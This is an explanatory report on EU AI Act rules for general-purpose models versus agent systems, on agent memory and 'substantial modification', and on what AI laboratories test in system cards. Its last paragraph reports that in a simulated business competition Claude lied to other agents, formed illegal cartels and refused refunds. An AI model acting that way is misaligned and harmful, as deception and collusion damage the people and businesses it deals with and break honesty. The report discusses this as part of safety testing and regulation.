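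### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Recital 97 states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

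Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model and the agent system are regulated separately, and their providers can have different duties. Memory falls mainly under the rules for systems. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues interpret as covering an agent that accumulates memories.

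Nannini and colleagues think it is difficult to decide when an agent that keeps notes has changed too much. The EU AI Act distinguishes changes that a provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system still complies or what it is for. Six months of notes could alter an agent's behaviour without anyone changing its software. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

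Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on whether it has a memory. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent usually isn't. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including models used in agents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. For now, the law gives regulators more power over the model than over what an agent has stored, though some rules for systems, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, already apply.

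The division is less strict in practice. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems. But signatories accept that they should consider the system architecture and other software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A developer that sells an agent with built-in memory can easily foresee that the memory will fill up. The code also warns that information about the causes of an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. This is especially likely when the agent rewrites its memory, so a company that wants to investigate incidents needs to keep old versions.

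### What the laboratories assess

AI companies publish a *system card* with the results of safety tests when they release a new model. Despite the name, these cards contain little about groups of agents. Will Anderson found in August 2026 that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other group test in any company's cards was Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Companies may run other tests that they don't publish.

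Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 acknowledges that a model may become misaligned in some contexts but not others. Anderson considers the report's judgement of present risks broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates the chance that many agents will fail together. Anderson also expects the report's arguments to weaken as models improve and companies train them to work in groups.

Testing several agents together can lead to a fix in one model. In the business competition, Claude lied to the other agents, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training meant to make the model good at business and hard for hostile agents to exploit. It left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.
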